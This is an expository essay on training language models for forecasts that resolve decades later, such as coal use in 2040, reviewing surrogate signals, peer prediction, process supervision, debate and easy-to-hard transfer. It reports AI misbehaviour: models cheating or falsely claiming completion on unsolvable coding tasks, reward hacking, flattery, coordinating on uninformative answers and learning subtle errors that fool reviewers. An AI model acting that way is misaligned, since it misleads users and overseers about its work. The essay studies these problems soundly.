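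The computer scientist Richard Sutton developed a learning method from this idea in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). One of his examples is forecasting, on each day of the week, whether it will rain on Saturday. An ordinary learner waits until Saturday and compares every forecast with the weather. A temporal-difference learner adjusts Monday's forecast as soon as Tuesday's is available. In its simplest form, the rule is

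new pₜ = pₜ + α(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ),

where α is a small step size. For the last forecast before Saturday, the actual weather takes the place of pₜ₊₁.

Over many weeks, that last step lets Saturday's weather correct Friday's forecasts, which then correct Thursday's, and so on back to Monday's. Without it, the rule only makes forecasts agree with later ones. Suppose a model gives the coal question 30% every year from 2026 to 2040, while the evidence supports 10%. Every difference pₜ₊₁ − pₜ is zero, so the rule never changes the model. If the forecasts move, the martingale condition guarantees that they settle down, but they can settle on a wrong value.

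A developer could try to build the chain from the other end, training one-year forecasts on real outcomes, two-year forecasts on the one-year forecasts, and so on up to fifteen years. But any bias passes from each stage to the next. If each stage adds one percentage point in the same direction, the fifteen-year forecast is 15 points off, and nobody can measure the error until 2041. The method also works best when similar situations recur, as they do with weekly weather. The year 2033 happens only once, so there are no earlier examples of what forecasters think seven years before 2040.

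Another version requires no waiting. A model whose training text ends in 2024 can forecast coal in 2040, and a developer can score that forecast against the best ones available in 2026. The model would learn to anticipate how opinion changed between 2024 and 2026, which is useful if opinion changed because of good evidence. It would also learn any mistakes in the 2026 forecasts.

In all of these versions, the developer must adjust only the earlier forecast. If the reward also penalises the later forecast for changing, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring new information.

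### Early measurements

Another approach is to measure something in the world that usually goes with the final result, rather than rely on a forecast made next year, which is still an opinion. *The Surrogate Index*, a 2019 paper by the economists Athey, Chetty and colleagues, develops a version of this for programmes whose benefits take years to appear, such as job training.

Let Y be the result that arrives late, such as a person's employment over the next nine years, and let S be a set of early measurements, such as their employment in the first eighteen months. The researcher needs older data on people for whom both are known, and uses them to estimate the average late result for each pattern of early measurements:

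h(S) = E[Y | S].

In a new experiment, the researcher measures S for people with and without the training and compares the average of h(S), the surrogate index, between the two groups. Suppose 60% of the trained people have a job after eighteen months, compared with 50% of the others. Suppose older data show that people with a job at that point go on to work 70% of the time over nine years, and people without one 30%. The average index is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54% for the trained group and 50% for the others, so the estimated long-run effect is four percentage points.

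The method makes three main assumptions. People must enter the programme at random, or in a way the researcher can adjust for. The relation between early and late results must be the same in the old data as in the new experiment. The programme must affect the late result only through the early measurements. If training also taught people something that helped them only after five years, h(S) would not include that benefit.

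Athey and colleagues tested whether early results could stand in for late ones, using a job-training experiment in California that had run long enough to show both. Employment in the first six quarters would have given an accurate estimate of the effect on average employment over nine years. Its standard error was also 35% smaller than the direct estimate's, because using early employment leaves out some of the chance events that affect people later. The case was favourable because the early and late results both measured employment and there was plenty of past data on the labour market.

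Early signals can also mislead, as they did with the heart drugs encainide and flecainide. After a heart attack, people who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die. The drugs suppress these beats, so many doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, took patients whose extra beats had already been suppressed by a drug and gave them either a drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The early measurement had improved as hoped, but the drugs also affected the heart in ways that it didn't capture.

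For coal, S might include the number of power plants that close by 2028, orders for new ones, and the price of batteries. A model could then receive a reward in 2028 for a forecast close to h(S). These early measurements are probably informative, because coal plants can run for decades and plants ordered by 2028 could still be burning coal in 2040. But h(S) has to be estimated from older data, which cover only a few separate fifteen-year periods. The relation between closures and consumption may also change. If a government pays companies to close old plants, closures will rise, but the remaining plants might run for more hours.

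The index is therefore a long-range forecast produced by a statistical formula. Training a model to match it teaches the model to forecast as well as the formula does, with the same errors. On the surgery question, the index could provide an earlier estimate of an operation's average effect, but it can't estimate the effect on one patient.

### Agreement with other forecasters

The last signal doesn't depend on any events. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that will resolve too late or never. They divide forecasters into two groups that don't communicate, and reward each person for how closely they predict the other group's median forecast.

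The method relies on forecasters expecting the other group to try hard. Suppose the right probability is θ and the other group's median is m = θ + e, where e is its error. With a squared penalty, the best report for somebody with information I is

E[m | I] = E[θ | I] + E[e | I].

If the forecaster has no reason to think the other group will err in a particular direction, the last term is zero and the forecaster's best report is their honest estimate of θ.

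In an experiment on questions that did resolve, people working under this reward were about as accurate as people whose reward depended on the outcomes. The researchers also used the method on questions that nobody could resolve, such as how many lives different COVID-19 policies would save. The first result is more informative because it can be checked against outcomes. However, the questions in that experiment resolved soon, and people may know less about each other's likely errors on them than on a question that experts have debated for years.

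An analyst who has found good evidence for 10% on the coal question, but expects the other group to say 30%, gets the best score by reporting 30%. The reward therefore discourages forecasts that could correct a common mistake. If everyone shares the mistake without knowing it, they all report honestly and receive high scores because their wrong forecasts agree.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. The method tries to reward people for reporting what they have seen, even when it is unusual. Suppose two analysts each study a different country and report whether its coal use looks likely to collapse. If one sees signs of collapse, there is a 60% chance that the other does too. If one doesn't, the chance is only 20%. The scoring program uses the first analyst's report to forecast a 60% or 20% chance that the second will report signs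 of collapse, then gives that forecast a Brier score.

If the second analyst is honest, the first does best by being honest too. An analyst who has seen signs of collapse expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting them and 0.40 for denying them. An analyst who hasn't seen any expects a penalty of 0.16 for telling the truth and 0.32 for lying. Reporting a rare observation can therefore lower an analyst's expected penalty, because the program compares the report with how often such observations occur together, not with the majority view.

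However, the analysts can lower their penalty by ignoring the evidence. With these numbers, each analyst sees signs of collapse a third of the time, and two honest analysts have an average penalty of 0.19. If both always report no signs, the program forecasts a 20% chance that the other analyst will report signs, which never happens, so the penalty is only 0.04. Neither analyst gains by returning to honesty alone. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested a related scheme with people playing a repeated game online. The players learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, but most players told the truth when their pay didn't depend on agreement.

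Language models could probably coordinate this way more easily than people can. Two copies of one model have the same tendencies without communicating, and even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. A developer could reduce the problem by using models trained on different data, but everything those models learned about 2040 would still come from people who don't know what will happen then.

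### When a model trains hard on a stand-in

A signal can track accuracy well among existing models and still be a poor reward. Suppose a signal is the sum of an answer's quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. Picking the answer with the best signal out of 100 still gives an answer far above average, though half of its apparent advantage is error. But RL changes the model that produces the answers, and if the error is easier to increase than the quality, training will increase the error. Paleka and colleagues warn of this problem with consistency and note that a model that answers 50% to everything passes several of their checks.

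Dragonevskiy trained small language models against a program that searched for profitable bets on their answers. Contradictions between an event and its opposite fell by about a factor of a hundred, and the improvement carried over to a type of check that the training hadn't used. But half of the training runs collapsed into uninformative answers. A larger model, with seven billion parameters, had very few contradictions but was almost totally confident on most questions. A model that gives every event either 0% or 100%, and the reverse to its opposite, never fails the check on opposites. These are early results from a single author and fairly small models, but the failures are the ones the mathematics predicts.

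The collapse stopped when he added a reward for calibration, with no loss of accuracy on other tasks. That reward requires questions with known answers, as does the accuracy term in Yuan and colleagues' method. Both cases suggest that a consistency reward is much safer when combined with some real outcomes than on its own.

Developers of commercial chat assistants face a similar problem with advice about people's lives. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the outcomes that matter, such as whether somebody later regrets a decision or makes progress towards a goal, take weeks or longer to appear and are hard to observe. Developers therefore train on signals that are available immediately, such as engagement and users' approval. An assistant can score well on these by agreeing with a user who is making a mistake, or by keeping an exhausted user talking late into the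 night.

The paper relies on other researchers' measurements. In one study it cites, people readily took personal advice from AI systems, but their well-being didn't improve. In another, flattering models made people more dependent on them and less inclined to help others. OpenAI has also withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering. These findings fit the argument, but they don't show how much of the harm comes from training harder on engagement.

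Anderson and colleagues recommend measuring regret and progress after a delay, and judging whole series of conversations instead of single replies. These measurements would be closer to what users need, but a person's regret after a month is still an early signal of how a decision will look in ten years. A developer who used that regret as a reward signal would still have to check what happened later to at least some users.

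## Judging the reasoning when the result cannot be checked

A developer can reward good reasoning instead of replacing the missing answer with a measurable stand-in. People often trust a conclusion because the reasoning behind it is good. Nobody could watch the James Webb Space Telescope unfold in space before its launch, but engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Ought's 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* uses this example to argue that people should score the steps of a model's reasoning (process supervision) rather than only the final result (outcome supervision).

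### Ought's case for short steps

The method breaks a long task into short ones that each make sense alone. People then show the model how to do each short task, or score its attempts. For example, to work out whether iron supplements would help you, a model could search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial and whether its subjects resembled you, discard those that fail either test, and summarise the rest. A person can check in a few minutes whether a study was a randomised trial, without waiting to see whether the iron helps anyone. People can also score the model's choice of steps, so it can learn to split up the task too.

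Ought gives two reasons for training AI on its reasoning steps instead of results. The first is that people can judge a short step today, even for policy decisions and forecasts over decades, where gathering results is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". The second is safety. A very capable system trained on a measured result may learn to raise the measure without doing the job, for instance by tampering with a sensor. If people understand what each part of a system is for and train it only for that purpose, there is no overall measure to tamper with.

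Both reasons need some qualification. A person's approval of a step is also a measure, and a model can learn to win approval with steps that only look right. Engineers trusted the plan for the telescope because of earlier results for its parts, including ground tests of the mirrors and sunshield. Some parts of the coal question have a similar record, such as how long power stations last, but others don't, such as how a government will respond to cheap batteries in 2035.

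Ought also admits that end-to-end training, which adjusts every part of a system at once to improve the final score, almost always does better than process-based methods on any single measure. It replaced more structured methods in image recognition and language processing, and nobody knows how to make the structured ones competitive again. Ought hoped that an evaluator built into a process-based system might protect it by rejecting any change that would make the purpose of each part less clear. A reader objected that whoever ran the system would be under strong pressure to optimise the overall result, and would have little reason to install such an evaluator. For the coal question there is no overall result to optimise before 2041, so the pressure would be to optimise whatever stand-in signal the developer had found.

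### A judge who has not read the article

Even a short step is hard to judge in a subject you know nothing about, which was Stuhlmüller's difficulty with the eye surgery. Ought's response was factored evaluation, in which the expert can produce an answer in any way they like and only the checking is split up. Ought tried this with human participants in 2019. One demonstration used a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp.

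Two people act as experts and read the article. One answers honestly, while the other tries to get a wrong answer accepted. The judge hasn't read the article and has to work out which answer to accept:

1. The judge asks whether the project could have worked. One answer is that it couldn't, because of fundamental problems with the approach. The other is that it could have, if military commanders hadn't opposed it. Both sound plausible.
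2. The judge asks for the best argument for preferring one answer to the other. The reply is that the television programme *MythBusters* proved that people can build a boat from pykrete.
3. The judge asks how strong this argument is. One expert calls it strong, and the other replies that some claims refute it.
4. The judge splits the question again. If the claim is true, does it refute the argument? And is it true? The claim is that the programme's makers doubted the method would work at full size.
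5. Each expert supports an answer with a quotation. In one, the makers conclude that pykrete is bulletproof. In the other, they build a small boat but doubt that anybody could build an aircraft carrier that way. The second quotation settles the matter.

Because the claim is true, the judge can conclude that a small boat is weak evidence about an aircraft carrier. This supports the answer that the project couldn't have worked.

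Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the fuller version of the game, in which each sub-question goes to a new judge, who also chooses between an honest and a deceptive answer and may ask further sub-questions. The text was a music review. Each judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions, and the experts could lie about anything except quotations. An expert who defends a false answer to the original question has to defend false answers to sub-questions, until a short passage contradicts one of them. If judges reliably chose the honest answer at every level, a developer could reward models for answers to very large questions using only judgements that people can make.

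### What Ought found

Honest answers did not reliably win, and by October 2019 Ought had not shown that the method worked dependably even on reading comprehension. Participants didn't discover good questioning strategies by playing, as the researchers had hoped. The trees of sub-questions also grew very large. One included 42 sub-questions and 195 pieces of work by 22 people over more than two months, without reaching a verdict. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts argued over a single branch and conceded the rest.

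Ought (2020) tested a simpler version in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a short argument for the claim from sub-claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against each step. Judges saw one step without the others, and a claim counted as true only if they accepted every step.

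On 49 arguments with an average of 4.2 steps, this procedure classified 69% of the claims correctly, while judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. It accepted one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The 69% figure makes the procedure look better than it is, because the researchers chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. Two other rules gave 59% and 55%, and calling every claim false would have given 51%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read.

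Ought also looked at nine false claims that had passed under one of these rules. In eight, the judges had not noticed that evidence was missing. One was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its politics. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and so could not say that evidence was missing.

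Ought later turned to forecasting, and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant. Ought says Elicit's design is still based on supervising the reasoning.

### Newer tests with judges who lack the knowledge

Models can now do the splitting that Ought's participants did by hand. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, divide questions into sub-questions, answer them, and pass the sub-questions it was unsure about to ordinary people. They tested this on the questions where the model had been least confident. People's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long reading passages, 18 on very hard academic questions, and 10 on factual searches, though each figure comes from at most about 30 questions.

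Splitting questions into sub-questions did not help on three tests of spotting deception. The sub-questions covered what a conversation was about, and apparently none covered whether a speaker was being deceptive. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says the objective "disappeared at the decomposition step".

Other researchers have studied debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, who usually sees the whole exchange, picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and 507 people took part across the experiments. After a debate, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one side, which was wrong half the time, accuracy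 did not clearly change (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Accuracy was highest with a weighted vote among several judges, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The starting figures are low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. But 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Training a model would also take far more judgements than people could give, and the results with model judges were mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance.

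People judging claims about COVID-19 showed a similar pattern in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consulting a single adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment in which more capable advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often regardless of which side the advisers defended. Ordinary training on human approval is more like consulting a single adviser than judging a debate, because the person scoring an answer usually hears no case against it.

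Debate seems to help most when the debaters can read a passage that the judge can't see. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier work found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic. All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed them to score the judges. Two models debating coal in 2040 may bring up a statistic the judge overlooked or expose a bad argument, but neither can quote a source that reports the outcome.

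### Ten steps towards coal in 2040

The table splits the coal question into ten steps and lists what a judge could check each one against today.

| Step | What a judge can check it against |
|---|---|
| 1. How much coal did the world burn in 2025? | Published statistics |
| 2. How much of it did China, India and everybody else burn? | Published statistics |
| 3. How far would China's use have to fall, given the others? | Arithmetic |
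| 4. How old are today's coal plants, and how long do such plants run? | Plant records |
| 5. When will new solar power and batteries cost less than running those plants? | Prices so far |
| 6. How fast will demand for electricity grow? | Growth so far |
| 7. How much coal will steelmaking still need? | Current methods and orders |
| 8. Will China and India restrict coal? | Current policy |
| 9. How likely is a surprise that no other step covers? | Very little |
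| 10. Do the answers add up to the stated probability? | Arithmetic, plus a view of which risks go together |

The third step shows how splitting can help. Suppose China burns 55 of every 100 tonnes, India 15 and the rest of the world 30. If the rest of the world halves its use and India's stays level, China has to go from 55 to below 20, a cut of nearly two thirds. Anybody can check that arithmetic, and it makes the question much clearer. But the chance that China cuts its use by two thirds in fifteen years is another forecast that can't be checked until 2041. Every branch in the Habakkuk game could end in a quotation, but at least five branches here end in somebody's opinion about the future, which a judge can find reasonable or unreasonable but can't check.

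Even good steps add up to an unreliable whole. If all ten are necessary, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
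| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 78% |

A figure of around 95% is realistic for simple factual steps. In *FineVerify* (2026), models split a search question into requirements and checked each one against documents they had retrieved. Human reviewers agreed with 114 of 118 checks by one model and 142 of 148 by another, about 96% for each. At those rates, ten checks in a row would all be right 66% to 71% of the time. Steps 5 to 9 of the coal question are much harder than looking something up in a document.

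The 60% figure assumes that each step is done only once and that any mistake ruins the forecast. If three people or models do each step and the majority decides, a step that each gets right 95% of the time comes out right 99.3% of the time, and all ten steps come out right 93% of the time. This requires the three to make independent mistakes, but energy analysts tend to make the same ones. Also, not every mistake ruins a forecast. Overestimating the life of a power station by one year barely changes the answer, and some errors cancel out.

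Combining the sub-answers takes more than multiplying their probabilities. Suppose coal falls below half only if China and India both make deep cuts, and the right probability for each is 30%. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 9%. If both would happen with cheap batteries and neither without them, it is 30%. The sub-answers are correct in both cases, but the forecasts differ by a factor of three. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* regards this as an unsolved problem for debate and related methods. They were designed for chains of deduction and don't have a good way to combine uncertain sub-answers that depend on one another.

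A judge who sees only one step at a time also cannot evaluate the choice of steps. The judge can approve ten sound steps without noticing that an eleventh, which would have changed the answer, is missing. Ought's judges made this mistake with the film reviews, even though a second expert was looking for gaps. An analyst in 1970 could have produced an excellent list of steps about future coal use that never mentioned solar panels.

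Developers can also train a model to choose which steps to take. *DecomposeRL* (2026) uses RL to train a model to generate sub-questions that help verify a claim. But another language model provides five of the seven rewards, and the trained model may inherit that judge's blind spots, according to the paper. The method also gives the model a document containing the evidence from the start, and nobody can provide such a document for a question about 2040.

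### Marking the steps in mathematics

Researchers have compared supervising final answers with supervising reasoning steps most directly in mathematics, where they can check both. In a 2022 study of school word problems by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, models trained only on final answers got about as many answers right as models trained on the steps, and needed less human labelling. But getting the reasoning right required scores for the steps, or a trained model that imitated such scores. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.4% of those from their best system contained reasoning errors, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

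In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that judging each step gave a larger advantage on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps as right, wrong or neutral, and a scoring model learned to predict their labels. It scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was right, as in the coal example. When it picked the highest-scoring of 1,860 attempts at each problem, its choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a scoring model trained only on final answers.

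Developers nevertheless moved to scoring outcomes. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely by RL with programs that checked the final answer. Its researchers had also tried scoring steps, but listed this among their unsuccessful attempts. They found steps hard to define and hard to label in large numbers, and a model could learn to exploit a trained step-scorer. Ye and Benton (2026) note in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* that training against automatic checkers has since brought large improvements in mathematics, logic puzzles and programming.

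Scoring steps was the worse option here because another signal was easier to obtain and more reliable. No such signal exists for coal, so the result is weak evidence that process supervision would fail there. The earlier successes are also only weak evidence that it would work, because a mathematician can usually tell whether a line of algebra follows from the one before, while an energy analyst has no comparable test for a claim about Chinese policy in 2035. Of the three complaints, the one about exploitable scorers is the most likely to apply to coal.

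### Approval is not correctness

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, develops that complaint into a general argument that, on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, a reviewer's approval doesn't show that the work is right. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, would have approved of a careful argument that assumed light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Experiments, beginning with Michelson and Morley's in 1887, eventually changed their minds, but reviewers of long-range forecasts have no such experiments to correct them.

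Training on a reviewer's approval penalises the errors that the reviewer catches, so the reviewer may miss a larger share of those that remain. Suppose a model makes 8 obvious errors and 2 subtle ones in every 100 steps, and the reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. The reviewer misses 2.4 of the 10 errors, or about a quarter. After training, the obvious errors might fall to 0.5 while the subtle ones stay at 2. The reviewer would then miss 1.65 of the 2.5 errors, which is fewer than before but about two thirds of the total.

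The outcome is worse if subtle errors make a step more convincing. If training raises the number of subtle errors from 2 to 6, the reviewer misses about 4.9 errors, twice as many as at the start. But the number the reviewer catches falls from 7.6 to about 1.7, so the work appears much better. A forecasting model might learn this way to cite a precise growth rate when an honest analyst would admit that nobody knows it.

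Current models already sometimes cheat or misreport their work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites developers' own tests on coding tasks that have no solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, and a coding task has a checker that exposes false claims. The paper focuses on work that has no checker. It adds that models may make mistakes unlike any that reviewers have learned to look for, and that a large volume of output leaves less time to examine each piece.

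Splitting still helps whenever the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but how often that is true for such research is an open question. Researchers could learn more by testing judges on problems whose answers exist but are unknown to both the judges and the models. In forecasting, they could have people rate the reasoning behind thousands of past forecasts, then check whether higher-rated reasoning came with better Brier scores. A positive result would still be evidence only about questions that resolve in months. The paper's other candidate approach is to train on tasks with trustworthy answers and rely on the skill transferring to questions without them.

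### Renewing scarce expert feedback

Even experts with good judgement can seldom assess enough answers to train a model. Developers usually train a grader to imitate the expert, then train the model to score well with the grader. Once the model has trained heavily this way, the grader's scores for its answers keep rising while the expert's scores fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it also happens with other stand-in signals.

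To deal with it, Ye and Benton tested stopping the training at intervals, having the expert write detailed comments on the model's latest answers, and updating the grader with those comments before continuing. In their tests, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments. A larger Claude model stood in for the human expert, so they could measure what unlimited expert feedback would achieve. With around 100,000 expert scores, the models' marks out of 100 rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain each method that used less expert feedback recovered.

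| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Rewrite the grader's instructions after new feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times less feedback | About 35%, with 30 times less |
| Retrain the grader on new feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times less, or all of it with 3 times less | All of it, with 10 times less |

Rewriting the grader's instructions helped with stories, but for plans it was no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Retraining the grader worked for both. A grader that learned only from the expert's numerical scores, without the written comments, became exploitable within 200 training steps after every update, probably because a score alone doesn't identify what was wrong.

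These results come from two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and the expert was a language model, which is more consistent and patient than a person. Ten times less feedback still means something like 10,000 reviews, or 5,000 hours of an expert's time at half an hour each. That is a large saving, though, and many organisations could afford 5,000 hours but not 50,000.

The experiment's definition of success is a problem for the coal question. A model recovers all of the gain if it satisfies the expert as fully as a model trained on the expert directly. If energy experts say 30% when the evidence supports 10%, the method trains a model to answer 30% at a tenth of the cost. Ye and Benton say they address the case where experts can judge the work, but not enough of it.

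### Learning more from each result

In 2025 Elicit, now a company of its own, published *Against RL*, an essay that questions whether RL should be the main tool. The essay continues Ought's argument in a different form. It borrows psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Language models have learned to reason at length before they answer, but their training still turns each result into a simple, fixed adjustment. The essay calls this System 1 learning and argues for a System 2 version, in which a system works out what a result does and doesn't justify changing.

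Its example is a new product feature that hardly anyone uses. A good team asks whether the feature was badly built, whether users never wanted it, or whether it ran more slowly than in testing. If an earlier trial with users went well, the team can rule out some of these explanations. The team learns a lot from one failure, including which of its beliefs to keep. RL would need many failed features to learn the same thing.

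In the essay, Elicit also objects that RL can make reasoning hard to follow, as when an early version of DeepSeek's R1 mixed languages, and that it encourages models to exploit flaws in the reward. Elicit still expects RL to produce astonishing results before its faults become serious, and accepts that any replacement must also turn more computing power into better answers.

The point about data is the most relevant one for slow questions. When coal figures for 2040 arrive, an RL update will only push the model's forecasts up or down. A deliberate learner could go back over the ten steps and find that it was right about the age of the plants and wrong about demand for electricity. It could start in 2027, when the first figures for individual steps come in. But an explanation of why a forecast failed is also reasoning that somebody has to judge, often from a single case, and a plausible explanation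 can be wrong. The essay describes what such learning should achieve but not how to build it.

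## Whether skill learned on quick answers carries over to slow ones

If nobody can wait for the answers or reliably judge the reasoning, a developer can still train a model on questions that resolve soon and then use it on questions that don't. For example, the developer could reward forecasts up to 30 days ahead and then ask the model about coal in 2040. The developer would be hoping that training that improves the model's Brier score on 30-day questions also improves its expected score on fifteen-year ones. The improvement on fifteen-year questions could be much smaller and still be worth having.

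In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks where developers can grade answers automatically beyond mathematics and coding, and how far skill in automatically graded areas will spill over into others. Whether such training helps with the coal question depends entirely on this spillover. Toner sees some signs of it. Training on computer code made earlier models better at logical problems that involved no code, and models trained on mathematics learned general habits such as noticing a mistake and starting again. But she says researchers can't predict how well a model's skill at one task will carry over to another.

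She guesses that automatic grading will spread to a few more areas, and that models will then need only small hand-made training sets, perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples, for most other tasks. That would mean much less work to train models for legal work or trip planning, but for questions that take twenty years to answer, there have been only four separate periods since 1931 to take examples from.

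### Which skills could carry over

Forecasting combines several skills, and a month-long question exercises some of them much more than others. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Skill | What 30-day questions teach | Likely use for 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | To say 70% only when about 70% of such events happen | Some, though the right level of confidence changes |
| Base rates | How often such events happen in a month | The habit helps, but the rates are different |
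| Search | How to find news and official figures | Some, though plant ages matter more than this week's news |
| Weighing evidence | Which sources and arguments to distrust | Probably considerable |
| Slow causes | Very little, since they hardly move in a month | None |
| Allowance for surprises | That surprises are rare | Possibly harmful |
| Growth of uncertainty | Nothing beyond 30 days | None |

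Surprises show the problem most clearly. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an event that would transform demand for coal. The chance of at least one such event is 0.4% over 30 days and 54% over fifteen years. A model that ignores the possibility will make almost no mistakes on 30-day questions. By the formula used earlier for comparing forecasters, showing that 0.4% is a better forecast than zero would take about 3,800 independent 30-day questions.

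Short-range training might also reinforce bad habits. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested several families of models on events after their knowledge cutoffs. News articles improved the forecasts in some subjects and made them worse in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and to the latest developments. Rewards on monthly questions would probably teach a model to give less weight to rumours, since most of them soon come to nothing, but might not teach it to do the same with the latest developments, which often matter within a month.

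### From easy questions to hard ones

Most research on this kind of transfer is about going from easy questions to hard ones, rather than from quick answers to slow ones. *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* (Hase, 2024) tested models on college-level science questions. Models trained on high-school questions did as well as models trained on college questions, and models trained on third-grade questions did almost as well. The result held for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

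Hase points out that easy training data can even be better than hard data, because experts are expensive and often get hard questions wrong. But third-grade questions can't teach college physics, so the models presumably learned the physics from next-word prediction, and the extra training taught them to use it in an exam.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, ran a more demanding test with competition mathematics problems sorted into five difficulty levels. Using worked solutions and answers only from levels 1 to 3, they trained one model to solve problems and another, the evaluator, to score the steps of a solution. The evaluator then scored attempts at problems from all five levels during RL. The table shows the results for models with seven billion parameters.

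| Training | Right on levels 1–3 | Right on levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| RL on easy problems, rewarding right final answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| RL on all problems, with the evaluator also scoring steps | 45.4% | 14.9% |

Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the easy problems and by less than 3 on the hard ones. The test had about 260 hard problems, so the gain on those was seven more right answers, which could be chance.

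The evaluator was more useful for choosing among finished attempts. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of all the problems when the evaluator helped pick from 1,024 attempts per problem, compared with 46.0% for a majority vote among 256 attempts. The advantage over voting was larger on harder problems. Sun and colleagues conclude that the ability to evaluate solutions carries over better than the ability to write them.

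It seems plausible that skill learned on quick answers carries over to slow ones in mathematics, where the same rules decide whether a line of algebra is valid at every level. For forecasts, a developer could similarly train an evaluator on the reasoning behind 30-day forecasts and use it to score reasoning about 2040. But that evaluator would have learned that arguments for no change are usually right.

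Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, use unreliable answers instead of easy questions. A weaker model labels the training examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Researchers then measure how far the stronger model gets from the weaker model's performance towards that of a copy trained on correct labels. If the weaker model gets 60% right, the copy 80%, and the stronger model 70%, the stronger model has closed half the gap.

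For the coal question, human forecasters would be the weak teacher. A strong model might outdo them if it already represents the evidence better than they do and if their errors follow no pattern it can learn. But if they all lean towards 30% for the same reason, the model can learn to do the same. Without correct labels, nobody could measure how much of the gap the model had closed.

### What later studies found

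Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute both of the 2024 results on easy training data. They argue that the earlier studies relied largely on human ideas of difficulty, which hardly match what models find difficult. They instead estimated difficulty from the test results of thousands of language models, using a formula that psychologists developed for school exams. It gives the chance that a model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β as

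1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 3. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

One study sorted six sets of questions into ten levels of difficulty each, trained seven models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and with large gaps some models did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, a model trained on the easiest tenth improved on other easy questions, but the gains faded quickly from about the middle of the range.

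Some of these training sets were tiny. One set of science questions has only 1,170, so each tenth has 117, and training on a tenth produced almost no gain at any level. That may be only because 117 questions are too few to learn much from. The larger pattern is harder to dismiss because it appeared in two model families and at several model sizes.

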